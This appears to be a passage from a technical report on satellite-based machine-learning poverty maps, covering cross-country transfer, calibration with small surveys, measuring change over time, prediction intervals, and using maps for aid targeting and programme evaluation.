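Chi and colleagues found that a model trained in one country did best in neighbouring countries. Models also did better when the training countries resembled the target in traits such as population, income per person, inequality and whether the country is landlocked. A map-maker can look up all of these for an unsurveyed country and use them to choose training countries.

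Training only on similar countries means having less data, however, and the evidence is mixed on whether similarity or the amount of data matters more. For each of 59 countries, Marty and Duhaut trained a separate model on each of four data sources. The country's own survey worked best in 34 countries. In the other 25, the best source was the rest of the continent 12 times, all other countries 11 times and other continents twice. They identified the best source afterwards, using local labels. Without local labels, the practical course is to test each option on surveyed neighbours, hiding one neighbour at a time, and choose the one that works best there.

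Satellite data exist for every country, so a map-maker can standardise each input by subtracting the national average and dividing by the national standard deviation, as Chi and colleagues do. A village then enters the model as, for example, one standard deviation brighter at night than its country's average, so a country's overall darkness does not shift its predictions. The method assumes that such a village is about equally well off relative to the rest of its country, whichever country it is in. That could fail where most people are poor and one city produces nearly all the light.

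**Using a common index.** A common index needs comparable labels in the source countries and none in the target country. It makes the predictions comparable across borders but doesn't make them correct. Sierra Leone's offset arose even though Marty and Duhaut had built their index to be comparable worldwide.

A map-maker who knows the national average and spread of village wealth can shift and stretch the predictions to match. In the earlier example, with an r² of 0.65 and an offset of a full standard deviation, this raises R² from −0.35 to 0.61. R² stays below 0.65 because the adjusted predictions vary as much as true wealth, while the most accurate predictions would vary less. The average and spread can come from a survey that was too small or too poorly located to train a model, as long as it measured the same index.

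If no such survey exists, national accounts can be used instead. Hruschka, Gerkey and Hadley developed a way to turn a household's relative wealth into an absolute amount in *Estimating the absolute wealth of households* (2015). They found that the resulting poverty rates were consistent with the World Bank's, but warned that estimates for single households are very uncertain, especially for the wealthiest. Chi and colleagues adapted the method. They rank a country's cells by predicted wealth and assign amounts from a curve whose shape depends on the country's income per person and its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

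Chi and colleagues tested these amounts on 1,540 regions in 30 mostly rich countries, none of which resemble the countries in their training data. The r² with regional output per person averaged 0.50 within countries and was 0.59 when all regions were pooled. The pooled figure partly reflects each country's income, which was an input to the amounts rather than a prediction. The predictions also rose 1.35 times as fast as the regional figures, which the researchers attribute to a difference between two official series for output per person. An adjustment based on national statistics can be no more reliable than those statistics, which tend to be weakest in countries that also lack surveys.

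### How many local labels are enough

For a map with good ranking and a wrong level, a few dozen villages may be enough. Suppose that interviewers visit n randomly chosen villages, and the map-maker subtracts the average error found there from every prediction. The estimated offset is itself uncertain, which costs about (1 − r²)/n in R². Estimating a new slope as well roughly doubles the cost. With an r² of 0.65, the expected results are:

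| Villages surveyed | R² after correcting the offset | R² after correcting offset and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Surveying 25 households in each of 30 villages takes 750 interviews, a small fraction of a normal national survey. The villages have to come from the whole country. A sample from near the capital would measure only the error there, and correcting the whole map by that amount could make it less accurate.

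A sample of thirty villages can also show roughly whether the ranking itself has failed. If the sample shows an r² of 0.65, the true figure probably lies between about 0.4 and 0.8. That is enough to rule out a failure like the one in the refugee settlements, but not to tell a good map from a mediocre one.

A map that ranks badly needs retraining, which takes more labels. The published numbers come from different situations:

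- Ndung'u and colleagues had 608 labelled cells in three countries and used about half of them for training in each round. That raised the pooled R² to 0.40, which is useful for deciding where to send survey teams but well below the usual national scores.
- In the study by Marty and Duhaut, the countries where a local model worked best had a median of 520 survey clusters, and the others had 341. Somewhere around 300 to 500 clusters, a country's own survey seems to become more valuable than everyone else's.
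- Tempov did well with 144 local samples in Malawi, but it had already learned from an earlier census of the same country. The figure describes updating an old map, so it doesn't apply to a country with no labels at all.

None of these studies gradually increased the number of local labels in a country that was absent from training, so the number needed for retraining remains uncertain. With a small sample, a large network can fit 100 villages closely but learn little that applies elsewhere. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for estimates of averages with a simple correction that is learned from the local labels and given little weight if it doesn't help. A map-maker can follow the same principle by correcting the offset first, then the slope, and retraining the network only if that improves predictions for local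 villages left out of the fitting.

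## Using the map for a later year

Running a trained model on newer satellite images costs little, so a ministry with a 2018 map can soon have one for 2026. The new map may still identify the poor villages fairly well. The difference between the two maps is a much less reliable guide to which villages became richer.

### Why a good map can miss change

Wealth differs far more between places than it changes within one. *Limitations of Non-Traditional Data* (Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos, 2024) uses household surveys that returned to the same 2,128 places in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda between 2007 and 2021. Its asset index has a standard deviation of 1.00 over all places and years, but only 0.22 around each place's own average, so change over time makes up about 5% of the total variance (0.22²). A map that gave each place its correct long-run average every year would have an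 R² of about 0.95 for wealth in each year and 0 for change.

Satellite images vary widely for reasons unrelated to wealth. Fields turn green after the rains, clouds hide different months in different years, and new satellites carry different sensors. A model trained on images from a single season can underestimate a village's wealth in a dry year.

Subtracting one year's map from another's combines their errors. Suppose each year's map of the example country has an error variance of 0.10 against true village wealth, equivalent to an R² of 0.75. If the two maps' errors are unrelated, the mapped change has an error variance of 0.20, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. That is about three times the standard deviation of true changes, which is 0.15, as in the earlier noise calculation.

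Some errors repeat from year to year and cancel in the mapped change. A model that overestimates a village's wealth because the village lies on a highway will probably do so in both years. If the two errors have a correlation of c, the error variance of the mapped change is 0.20 × (1 − c).

| Correlation between the two maps' errors | Error variance of the mapped change | r² with true change | r² with change between two surveys |
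|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The last column accounts for survey noise, which limits even a perfect map of change to 0.32 in this example. The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that each map captures all of the true change. Using the same model and images from the same season for both years should help by making the errors more alike.

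### What earlier studies found

Yeh and colleagues reported in 2020 that their models explained 15% to 17% of the change in village wealth, based on two tests. The DHS draws new villages in each round, so the first test compared each village with the nearest one from an earlier round. The second used surveys that returned to the same households. A model with only night lights as input explained less than 1% of the change, probably because the lights at these places varied little over time.

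The r² rose to 0.35 for villages and about 0.50 for districts when the label came from a principal component analysis of changes in households' possessions. This analysis gives more weight to the items that people were gaining or losing. The resulting index measures something different from the change in the ordinary wealth index, so a map-maker can't update an old map simply by adding the new index to it.

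Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos had much less success. They trained one model to predict each place's average over the years and another to predict its deviations from that average. Across places, R² reached 0.52 for assets and 0.46 for consumption. Over time, it stayed below 0.04 for assets and 0.01 for consumption. Using only data from after 2013, when better sensors were available, hardly helped, and requiring at least three years between visits raised the R² for assets over time only to 0.07.

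The study's main image features came from a network trained on ordinary photographs and not retrained. A network trained directly on the survey labels did no better over time, probably because 6,401 observations were too few. The study is good evidence against measuring change with ready-made image features, but it does not show how well a network trained on far more satellite data would do.

Average change over many villages is easier to estimate than change in a single village. Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, predicted wealth across Uganda for 2006 to 2016. The average gain over the decade was only 0.15 standard deviations, far smaller than the model's typical error for one village. They still estimated that 209 places connected to the electricity grid in 2011 or 2012 gained 0.19 index points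 more than they would have without it (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.26). The comparison group was 3,235 places still without grid access in 2016.

The researchers left electricity out of the wealth index and night lights out of the inputs, so that the model could not treat a new connection as wealth. They also had to deal with shrinkage. In an analysis limited to places with DHS data, ordinary training gave an estimated effect of electrification of 0.13, with an interval that included zero. Penalising the average error in each fifth of the wealth distribution raised the estimate to 0.22, although it lowered the model's r². A map-maker who chose the model with the best r² would probably have concluded that electrification had no clear effect.

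### Tempov

*Dynamic, High-Resolution Wealth Measurement in Data-Scarce Environments* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of neural network on census extracts from four African countries. Transformers, which relate each part of an image to every other part, gave the most accurate estimates of both wealth and changes in wealth. Many of the same researchers built Tempov (2026), a transformer designed to follow places over time.

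Its pretraining is designed to reduce the effect of seasons. Zheng and colleagues gathered Landsat satellite images of about 250,000 settlements around the world, taken between 2001 and 2022, and formed three million pairs, each showing one place in two seasons of the same year. Two copies of the network each process one image from a pair, and training adjusts one copy until its output matches the other's. Wealth hardly changes within a year, so this favours features that stay the same when only vegetation and light differ. In a second task, the network predicts the content of hidden patches in one image, with the other season's image as the target. This should teach it how roads, buildings and fields fit together.

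Each pair comes from a single year, so the network learns to ignore seasonal changes but has to rely on the wealth labels to learn what economic growth looks like.

The researchers then fine-tune the network by freezing its original weights and training small correction matrices alongside them, which requires fewer labels than retraining everything. A final linear layer converts the network's 1,024 output numbers into a wealth estimate.

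The best test of Tempov uses pairs of censuses that cover the same places in Malawi (2008 and 2018) and Mozambique (2007 and 2017). All scores in the table are R² values.

| What is predicted | Information used | Malawi | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in the later census | The earlier census value, with no model | 0.42 | −0.71 |
| Wealth in the later census | Full census labels | 0.85 | 0.73 |
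| Ten-year change | Full census labels from both years | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Wealth in the earlier census | Full later census and 5% of the earlier labels | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Ten-year change | Full later census and 5% of the earlier labels | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The first row uses the old value as the prediction, and any updated map has to improve on this baseline. Its error is the change in wealth, and the average squared change was 58% of the variance in later wealth in Malawi and 171% in Mozambique. A stronger baseline shifts the old census values to match the new national average, which a small survey can estimate. A ministry should calculate this stronger baseline before paying for a model.

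The size of these changes partly explains why Tempov scores so much higher than earlier models. Ten years of change between two full counts gives a much clearer signal than a few years between two samples. The network also contributes, because several rival models trained on the same censuses did little better than chance.

A country with two full censuses already knows which places became richer, so the scores of 0.69 and 0.46 mainly show that satellite images contain information about change. The scores of 0.31 and 0.29 are closer to what a government with little data could expect, though even these models had a complete recent census. Zheng and colleagues also report that with 5% of the labels from each census, Tempov stayed reasonably accurate while the accuracy of several competing models fell to near zero. Those labels were still cleaner than DHS labels.

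Most ministries have old labels and new images. Trained only on labels from Malawi's 2008 census, Tempov kept much of its accuracy when predicting wealth in 2018, and adding 5% of the 2018 labels quickly improved it. It was less accurate when trained only on a 2016 survey, so the number and quality of labels can apparently matter more than their age.

Fine-tuning also mattered. When the researchers left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear model to its output, the average R² in Malawi was just 0.39. They warn that ready-made image features from other foundation models may have the same weakness. Anyone mapping with such features should test them on a later year first.

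Zheng and colleagues used Tempov to map African wealth in 2015 and 2025, in cells 6 km wide. The mapped changes broadly match trends in national income per person in eight selected countries, but this match can't show whether the changes are right for individual villages. Local warming and conflict also help predict the mapped changes. The link with warming is weaker evidence for the maps than it seems, because heat alters vegetation in the images whether or not households have become poorer.

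The training data contain no survey from 2025. Of the 34 countries, only six have one from 2023 or later, half have none after 2019, and Angola's dates from 2011. For most of the continent, the 2025 map is a forecast that still needs testing. Independent tests would be especially useful because Marshall Burke of Stanford co-authored all the studies with favourable results on change over time, from the 2020 study to Tempov.

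### Fewer surveys to check against

The DHS continues on a smaller scale with temporary funding. In early 2025, the US government cancelled a $236.8 million contract that was meant to run until 2029, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee, reports that this affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys in progress in 25 countries. The Gates Foundation gave $39 million, which lasts until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps the archive open and pays to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries.

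Map-makers can again request existing DHS data for new projects, which they could not do in the first half of 2025, and The DHS Program still supports its spatial data repository. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reported in May that 15 surveys were under way and that six new datasets had come out in six months. A UN task force plans to propose long-term arrangements in March 2027, but nobody has yet settled who will run or fund the programme after the Gates grant ends.

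Other surveys are at risk too. In *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the UN's Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, 45 of 68 responding statistical offices reported reduced funding since January 2025. Only about half of the offices contacted responded, and those with cuts may have been more likely to reply.

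Survey data were often old even before the cuts. The DHS returned to a country roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. The World Bank's *Measuring Welfare When It Matters Most* found that the latest household surveys in the Bank's poverty database were, on average, more than six years old in September 2023.

With fewer new surveys, more maps of recent years will rely on accuracy scores from earlier years. The countries that still run surveys will also be less typical, because those with their own money or an interested donor are more likely to continue. A model's average score in these countries may overstate its accuracy in a poorer country or one at war. If governments replace the DHS with their own questionnaires, map-makers will need to check that the asset questions still match before comparing new labels with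 old ones.

Each new survey is therefore a useful test of the map. Côte d'Ivoire had collected 37.8% of the data for its new demographic and health survey by early July 2026, according to Connectionivoirienne's *Enquête démographique et de santé (EDS-MICS 2026)* (2026). The latest Ivorian survey in Tempov's training data is from 2021. If the new survey includes cluster locations, researchers could use it to test the 2025 map before adding it to Tempov's training data.

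### When a map needs fresh labels

None of these studies measures how much accuracy falls each year, but the example country provides a rough range. Suppose a ministry keeps using an old map with an error variance of 0.10. Later changes in village wealth add to the error, and the variance of those changes grows steadily with time. In the slow case, the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.15 after five years. In the fast case, the average squared change after ten years is 58% of the variance between villages, as in Malawi.

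| Age of the map | R² with slow change | R² with fast change |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 years | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 0.17 |

A reasonable rule is to collect new labels before the average squared change in village wealth equals the map's error variance. At that point R² has fallen from 0.75 to 0.50, which takes about 22 years in the slow case but only about four in the fast one. A ministry can estimate how fast village wealth changes in its country from two past censuses, or from two surveys after subtracting their noise. Without such data, it should plan for new labels every four or five years, and sooner after a war, a severe drought or large movements of people. New images may keep a map accurate for longer, but the ministry can't know how much longer without new labels.

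If a full survey isn't possible, the 30-village check suggested for a new country also works for a new year. If the updated map ranks those villages no better than the old map or census does, the model needs retraining on new labels. Reporting changes in poverty requires comparable labels from both years, and the results should cover groups of villages rather than single villages.

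## Putting error margins on the map and deciding with it

A poverty map gives each village a single estimate without showing how far off it might be. A prediction interval adds a range meant to contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 90%. Most machine-learning maps don't include these intervals, but readers can estimate their width from the model's R².

### What an R² of 0.75 means for one village

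The definition of R² implies that the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is √(1 − R²) standard deviations of village wealth. At an R² of 0.75, that is half a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.64 typical errors to each side, so it is about 1.6 standard deviations wide.

The middle 90% of villages span about 3.3 standard deviations. So a map with an R² of 0.75 only halves the range a ministry would have to assume if it knew nothing about the village.

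| R² | Typical error, in standard deviations | Width of a 90% interval | Possible rank of a village predicted to be average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 2.3 | 12th to 88th percentile |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 21st to 79th percentile |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 30th to 70th percentile |
| 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 34th to 66th percentile |

The last row is the noise ceiling of the example country. Even a perfect model would have an interval 0.8 standard deviations wide there, because the interval is for the average that a survey of 25 households would find in the village, and that survey has its own error. An interval for the village's true average would be about 12% narrower at an R² of 0.75.

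### Conformal calibration, step by step

The calculation above gives every village the same margin, although some places are harder to predict than others. In 2026 work on Africa, Pettersson and colleagues let the margin vary by training a network to predict quantiles. The network takes satellite images of a neighbourhood and a probability, such as 5%, and returns the wealth value that the neighbourhood should fall below with that probability.

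This works because the training penalty weights guesses that are too low and too high differently. At the 95% level, the penalty is 0.95 for each point a guess is too low and 0.05 for each point it is too high. The total penalty is therefore smallest when the model predicts a value that 95% of similar-looking places fall below. The researchers use the 5% and 95% values as the ends of a 90% interval and the 50% value as the point prediction.

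These raw intervals were too narrow. They contained the survey value for only 79.5% of the neighbourhoods held out of training. Conformal calibration corrects this with labelled villages that the model has never seen:

1. Set aside some labelled villages. Pettersson and colleagues divided theirs into five folds, and in each round used three for training, one for calibration and one for testing.
2. Measure how far each calibration village falls outside its interval. If the interval is 20 to 40 and the survey value is 46, the miss is 6. A village inside its interval gets a negative miss, so a survey value of 37 gives −3.
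3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest. For 90% intervals and n calibration villages, pick the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 villages, that is the 90th.
4. Add this miss to both ends of every new interval. If it is 4, an interval of 25 to 45 becomes 21 to 49.

Step 3 assumes that a new village comes from the same population as the 99 calibration villages. Its miss is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th-smallest calibration miss. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its intervals will be wider. In the African data, the share of test neighbourhoods inside their intervals rose to 90.0%.

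### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage rate is an average over all villages. If 30% of villages are urban, the intervals could contain the survey value for 75% of urban villages and 96% of rural ones and still reach about 90% overall. A map-maker can calibrate urban and rural villages separately if each group has enough labelled villages, but no amount of data can guarantee 90% coverage for a particular village.

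For the intervals to be reliable, new places also have to resemble the calibration villages. Pettersson and colleagues published a map of Africa for 2021 with intervals, but they warn that nobody has established how often those intervals contain the true value. The calibration villages come from older surveys with displaced coordinates, while the map covers populated cells across the continent. A ministry that downloads the map should use the interval widths as a guide to where the model is less certain, rather than as 90% intervals.

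The same problem arises in an unsurveyed country or a later year. The researchers recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region where a programme will use the map. A 90% interval needs at least nine villages, but with so few the result depends heavily on which villages the interviewers visit. The true coverage is typically about 5 percentage points from the target with 30 villages, about 3 points with 100, and under 2 with 300. The 30-village check for a new country could therefore also supply rough error margins.

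### How wide the intervals are in Africa

Across the study's 38 African countries, the median width of the 90% intervals is 28.7 points on the 100-point International Wealth Index, despite the R² of 0.75. An interval of that width around the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and contains 39.7% of all neighbourhoods in the data. The intervals are wide across most of North Africa but not in Egypt, and their width has no clear relationship with wealth.

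Other satellite maps with a similar R² probably have equally wide intervals, since the width depends on the size of the errors. Switching to another standard network would not narrow them much. Pettersson and colleagues trained three on the same data, and the networks' R² ranged from 0.65 to 0.69. Halving the width would require raising R² from 0.75 to about 0.94, the noise ceiling in the example country.

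### Error margins for districts

Errors that a district's villages share don't cancel out in the district average, so the average needs a wider margin than it would if the errors were unrelated. Suppose a model's errors for single villages have a standard deviation of 0.30 and a district has 40 villages. If the errors were unrelated, the district average would typically be off by about 0.30/√40 = 0.05. If the villages also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.15, the district average is typically off by about 0.16, three times as much.

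Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, designed a procedure that accounts for both kinds of error. It is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing errors at random:

1. Predict wealth for every village, and record the model's error in each surveyed village and each surveyed district.
2. Add a randomly drawn village error to every village's prediction, then average the results by district.
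3. Add a randomly drawn district error to each district's average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times, and take the interval for each district from the spread of the results.

Conformal calibration of district figures requires accurate district values, which few countries have, whereas the bootstrap needs only the household survey used to train the model.

The researchers tested the procedure with census data from seven countries in Africa and Asia, drawing 100 simulated surveys from each. With gradient boosting, their 95% intervals contained the census value 86.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the standard linear model with its usual method for estimating uncertainty. That share also varied a lot between countries, ranging from 73% to 98% for gradient-boosting estimates of wealth.

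The study's formula for interval width uses the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would make it a 90% interval. If the coverage figures use the same limits, the intervals fall about 3 percentage points short of their target instead of 8.

The intervals around the wealth estimates contained the true value 91.8% of the time in districts that the simulated survey reached and 83.3% of the time in the others. The procedure can draw errors only from surveyed districts, so it gives unsurveyed ones intervals of about the same width, although predictions there are worse. Surveys choose villages in proportion to their population, so the districts they miss are mainly rural and thinly populated. Those districts need wider intervals than the procedure gives them, and they are often where a programme is looking for the poor.

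### Sorting places by a poverty line

Many programmes need to know only whether a place falls below a line. In a 2016 Center for Global Development post, the economist Justin Sandefur estimated that roughly 60% to 75% of clusters were sorted correctly. He considered that accurate enough for much academic research but not for social programmes. He also recalled that a 2005 review of the World Bank's research had raised the same worry about census-based poverty maps. The reviewers suspected that the Bank's claims about precision were seriously misleading.

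Ten years later, the point predictions of Pettersson and colleagues put 84% of neighbourhoods on the correct side of a line at 20 index points. That is progress, but the figure makes the map look better than it is. The error rates given earlier, 20% below the line and 13% above it, imply that about 35% of the neighbourhoods were below the line, so labelling every neighbourhood "above" would have been right about 65% of the time. Of every 100 neighbourhoods that the predictions placed below the line, about 23 were above it.

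In *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data*, Sartirano, Kalimeri and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's Relative Wealth Index for Indonesia with an asset index they built from the country's 2020 socioeconomic survey, which represents 513 regencies (roughly districts). The two indices had a rank correlation of 0.75 overall and 0.70 in regencies without any households in the 2002 survey that supplied Meta's Indonesian labels.

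The researchers then imagined that Indonesia's social protection card, meant for the poorest 14% of households, had used the map to choose places. The map picked out 38 of the 77 regencies that were poorest according to the survey. Some regencies it ranked among the poorest were in the richer half of the country according to the survey. Much of this mismatch follows from the correlation, since two normally distributed indices with a rank correlation of 0.75 would agree on only about 57% of the poorest 14%.

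A second test selected regencies, starting with the poorest, until they held a set share of the population. It gave the study's main result, an exclusion error of 32.8% of the people in eligible regencies. The published numbers are not quite consistent. The study puts the excluded population at 17.7 million, which is 32.8% of about 54 million people, or a fifth of Indonesia's population. But the programme's 14% share would be about 36 million people, and 17.7 million is about half of that. It is safer to conclude that between a third and a half of the people in the poorest regencies would have missed out.

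Errors in the map don't explain all of the disagreement. The survey came 18 years after the map's Indonesian labels, and the researchers stress that small choices in building an asset index can change the ranking considerably. The real programme selects households by a proxy for income, which neither index measures. Choosing whole regencies also misses poor households in richer ones. When the researchers checked the map against individual households, it ranked a poor household's regency below a better-off household's about 79% of the time. The figure was 72% for provinces, and random ranking would give 50%.

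### Letting the map abstain

A programme can avoid many of these errors by leaving doubtful places unclassified. The obvious rule is to call a neighbourhood "below" if its interval is entirely below the line, "above" if it is entirely above it, and "indeterminate" otherwise. Pettersson and colleagues tried this with a limit of 5% on both kinds of error.

| Rule, for a line of 20 | Truly below, called above | Truly above, called below | Neighbourhoods classified |
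|---|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Raw intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformal thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Ordinary conformal intervals are far wider than the programme needs, because they allow for errors that don't affect the decision. If the interval is 35 to 50 and the true value is 60, the interval is wrong, but the decision is the same because both are above the line.

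The researchers' own method, conformal thresholding, calibrates only for errors that put a neighbourhood on the wrong side of the line. It first takes the calibration neighbourhoods that are truly at or below the line and sorts them by the lower end of their intervals, from lowest to highest. With 100 of these neighbourhoods and a 5% limit on wrongly calling them "above", it uses the 96th to set the cutoff. If that neighbourhood's lower end is 24, the method calls a new neighbourhood "above" only when its lower end is over 24. A second calibration, on neighbourhoods truly above the line, sets the cutoff for "below" in the same way. A programme can choose a stricter limit for one error than for the other.

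The method classified twice as many neighbourhoods as ordinary conformal intervals and left about 31% undecided. Its 5% error limits are shares of all neighbourhoods on each side of the line, including the undecided ones, so the error rate among the neighbourhoods it classified was higher, at about 7%. The limits also hold only on average across the 38 countries. Whether a neighbourhood is "truly below" the line is judged from a survey of a couple of dozen households, so some neighbourhoods near the line are mislabelled.

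### Sending surveyors to the unclear places

Undecided places need another source of information, and a short survey is the natural one. Pettersson and colleagues built this into an aid procedure called SAFE, short for Screen And Follow up with Error control. It has three outcomes:

- Neighbourhoods that are confidently above the line get nothing.
- Neighbourhoods that are confidently below it get aid directly.
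- Surveyors visit the rest, and those found to be below the line get aid.

The programme sets the largest share of poor neighbourhoods it will accept leaving out. SAFE then sets how certain a prediction that a neighbourhood is poor must be for the programme to pay without a visit. Lowering this threshold reduces spending on interviews but sends more aid to better-off places. SAFE tries every threshold from 0 to 100% and keeps the one expected to leave the most aid money per poor neighbourhood reached.

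The researchers simulated this in 17 countries, each time with a model trained only on other countries. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods was eligible, a survey cost 100 per neighbourhood, and the budget was just enough to survey every neighbourhood. The table applies these prices to an invented country with 1,000 neighbourhoods, of which 250 are poor. The SAFE row is an illustration, not a result from the study.

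| Strategy | Neighbourhoods surveyed | Neighbourhoods paid | Payment to each | Poor neighbourhoods left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Survey everyone first | 1,000 | 0 | Nothing left | 250 |
| SAFE: exclude 500, pay 150 directly, survey 350 | 350 | 268 | 243 | 12 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 250 | 400 | 0 |

In the simulations, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average, than any other strategy a government could use. It did so at every permitted exclusion rate from 0 to 30%, and its results approached those of perfect knowledge as the permitted rate rose. It sent direct aid mostly to poor rural areas, and surveyors mostly to smaller cities and the edges of towns.

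The advantage depends on how much surveys cost relative to the budget. If the budget in the example were ten times as large, surveying everyone would take a tenth of it and leave 3,600 for each poor neighbourhood, against 4,000 with perfect knowledge. No map could then increase the payments by more than 11%. The method is therefore most valuable to a programme with little money per place. It also treats a neighbourhood just above the line like a rich one, so a programme using it may pay for a survey where giving the aid would do more good.

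### Averages from a map and a small survey

Researchers also use poverty maps as data, for example to estimate the average wealth of a region or a group of villages. The average of the predictions can be badly off. Shrinkage raises it for a poor region and lowers it for a rich one, and in a new country the whole map may be too high or too low. A small random sample of surveyed villages can correct the average:

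estimate = average prediction for all villages + average of (survey value − prediction) in the surveyed villages.

Suppose the predictions for a region's 10,000 villages average 34.0 on the wealth index. Interviewers survey 200 villages chosen at random. The survey values there average 29.5 and the predictions average 33.5, so the predictions are 4.0 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 34.0 − 4.0 = 30.0. It is half a point above the plain survey average because, according to the map, the sampled villages are half a point poorer than the region as a whole.

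Correcting the map with survey data gives a more precise estimate than using the survey alone. If village wealth has a standard deviation of 18 points, a survey of 200 villages gives a 95% margin of 2 × 18/√200, or about 2.5 points. Correcting the map requires estimating only its average error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 9 points, as they would with an R² of 0.75 once the offset is removed, the margin is about 1.3 points. A survey without a map would need 800 villages to match that.

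Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It gives an unbiased estimate however bad the map is, provided that the surveyed villages are a random sample of the places the estimate covers. A very bad map can, however, make the estimate less precise than one from the survey alone. A refinement therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight estimated from the data, and a weight of zero gives the survey-only estimate.

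Vadlamani and colleagues tested the method across borders by training a network on some African countries and using it to estimate average wealth across 7,872 villages in ten others. The predictions averaged 0.115 on the asset index, while the true average was −0.049, so the uncorrected map made these countries look richer than they were. With 200 surveyed villages, the weighted correction had 31% of the mean squared error of the survey alone, which would need about 645 villages to be as accurate.

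Their own method first adapts the predictions to the new countries by learning a simple adjustment from each village's prediction, night lights, urban or rural status and country. It divides the surveyed villages into five groups, fits the adjustment on four and measures the remaining error on the fifth, so that the adjustment is not tested on the villages used to fit it. It also estimates separate weights for the original predictions and the adjustment, so a useless adjustment does little harm when the sample is large. This lowered the error to 26% of the survey's, equivalent to about 760 villages. Most of the benefit came from the plain correction, and adaptation added a modest amount.

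The 200 villages came from all ten countries, about 20 from each. The test therefore gives little evidence about countries with no survey, where neither correction is possible. Correcting the average also does not reduce the uncertainty about individual villages.

### Measuring the effect of a programme

Someone who wants to know whether a road or a cash transfer made villages richer can compare the map's predictions for villages with and without it. Shrinkage makes the effect look too small. In the simplest model,

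prediction = k × true wealth + m + error,

where k is the slope of predictions on labels and m is a constant. Subtracting the average for untreated villages from the average for treated ones removes m, and the error averages out if it is unrelated to the programme. The remaining difference is k times the true effect.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, who measured the slope of 0.79 cited in the discussion of shrinkage, propose corrections that need no new survey. The map's makers estimate k on labelled villages held out of training and publish it with the map. Anyone who studies a programme then divides the measured effect by k, which restores the 4-point gain in the earlier example to about 5. The same map can then serve many studies.

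Dividing by k also widens the margin of error, here by 27%. The corrected effect is the right size on average, but the correction doesn't make an effect distinguishable from zero if it wasn't before.

Their second method, Tweedie's correction, doesn't assume that the straight line can simply be reversed for each village. It moves each prediction towards values that are more common on the map and then divides by k:

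corrected value = (prediction + σ² × slope of the log density) / k.

Here σ² is the variance of the error, and the density describes how common each predicted value is. The researchers apply the formula separately to treated and untreated villages. Within each group the added term averages to zero, so for a comparison of two averages this method is also equivalent to dividing by k. It can give different results from dividing by k in studies that depend on the individual values.

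Both methods assume that a programme changes the images in the same way as ordinary differences in wealth do. The slope k comes from comparing richer villages with poorer ones. If a programme's money goes on food and school fees, the images may hardly change, in which case dividing by 0.79 would still leave the estimated effect far too small.

The opposite error happened in Kenya. In *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact*, Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro (2021) used satellite photographs to re-evaluate a trial in which GiveDirectly gave $1,000 each to poor households in 328 randomly chosen villages, with 325 more villages for comparison. A neural network outlined every building in the area, and they found that each transfer added 7.9 square metres of building. They then used survey data on untreated households to estimate how much wealth usually goes with each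 extra square metre of house, which was about $54 in international prices.

This gave a wealth gain of $425, compared with $556 in the original household survey. The agreement is encouraging but imprecise, since the satellite estimate's 95% interval ran from $61 to $788 and the survey's from $485 to $626. Night lights showed no effect.

When Huang and colleagues used the area of tin roofs instead of all buildings, the estimated gain was about twice the survey's. Only families with thatched roofs could join the programme, so recipients had a special reason to spend the money on a new roof, which made them look richer from above than they were. The researchers could leave roofs out because they had chosen which features to measure. They couldn't do this with a network trained to predict wealth from whole images, and dividing its result by k would make the overestimate worse.

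Ratledge and colleagues' study of electrification in Uganda avoided this risk through its choice of wealth index and inputs. Its results are also the best argument for using maps this way. Using the surveys alone gave an effect of similar size, but its interval included zero because the surveys visited different villages each time. A model trained without any Ugandan data gave nearly the same effect as one trained with it, although its r² in Uganda was 0.50 instead of 0.63.

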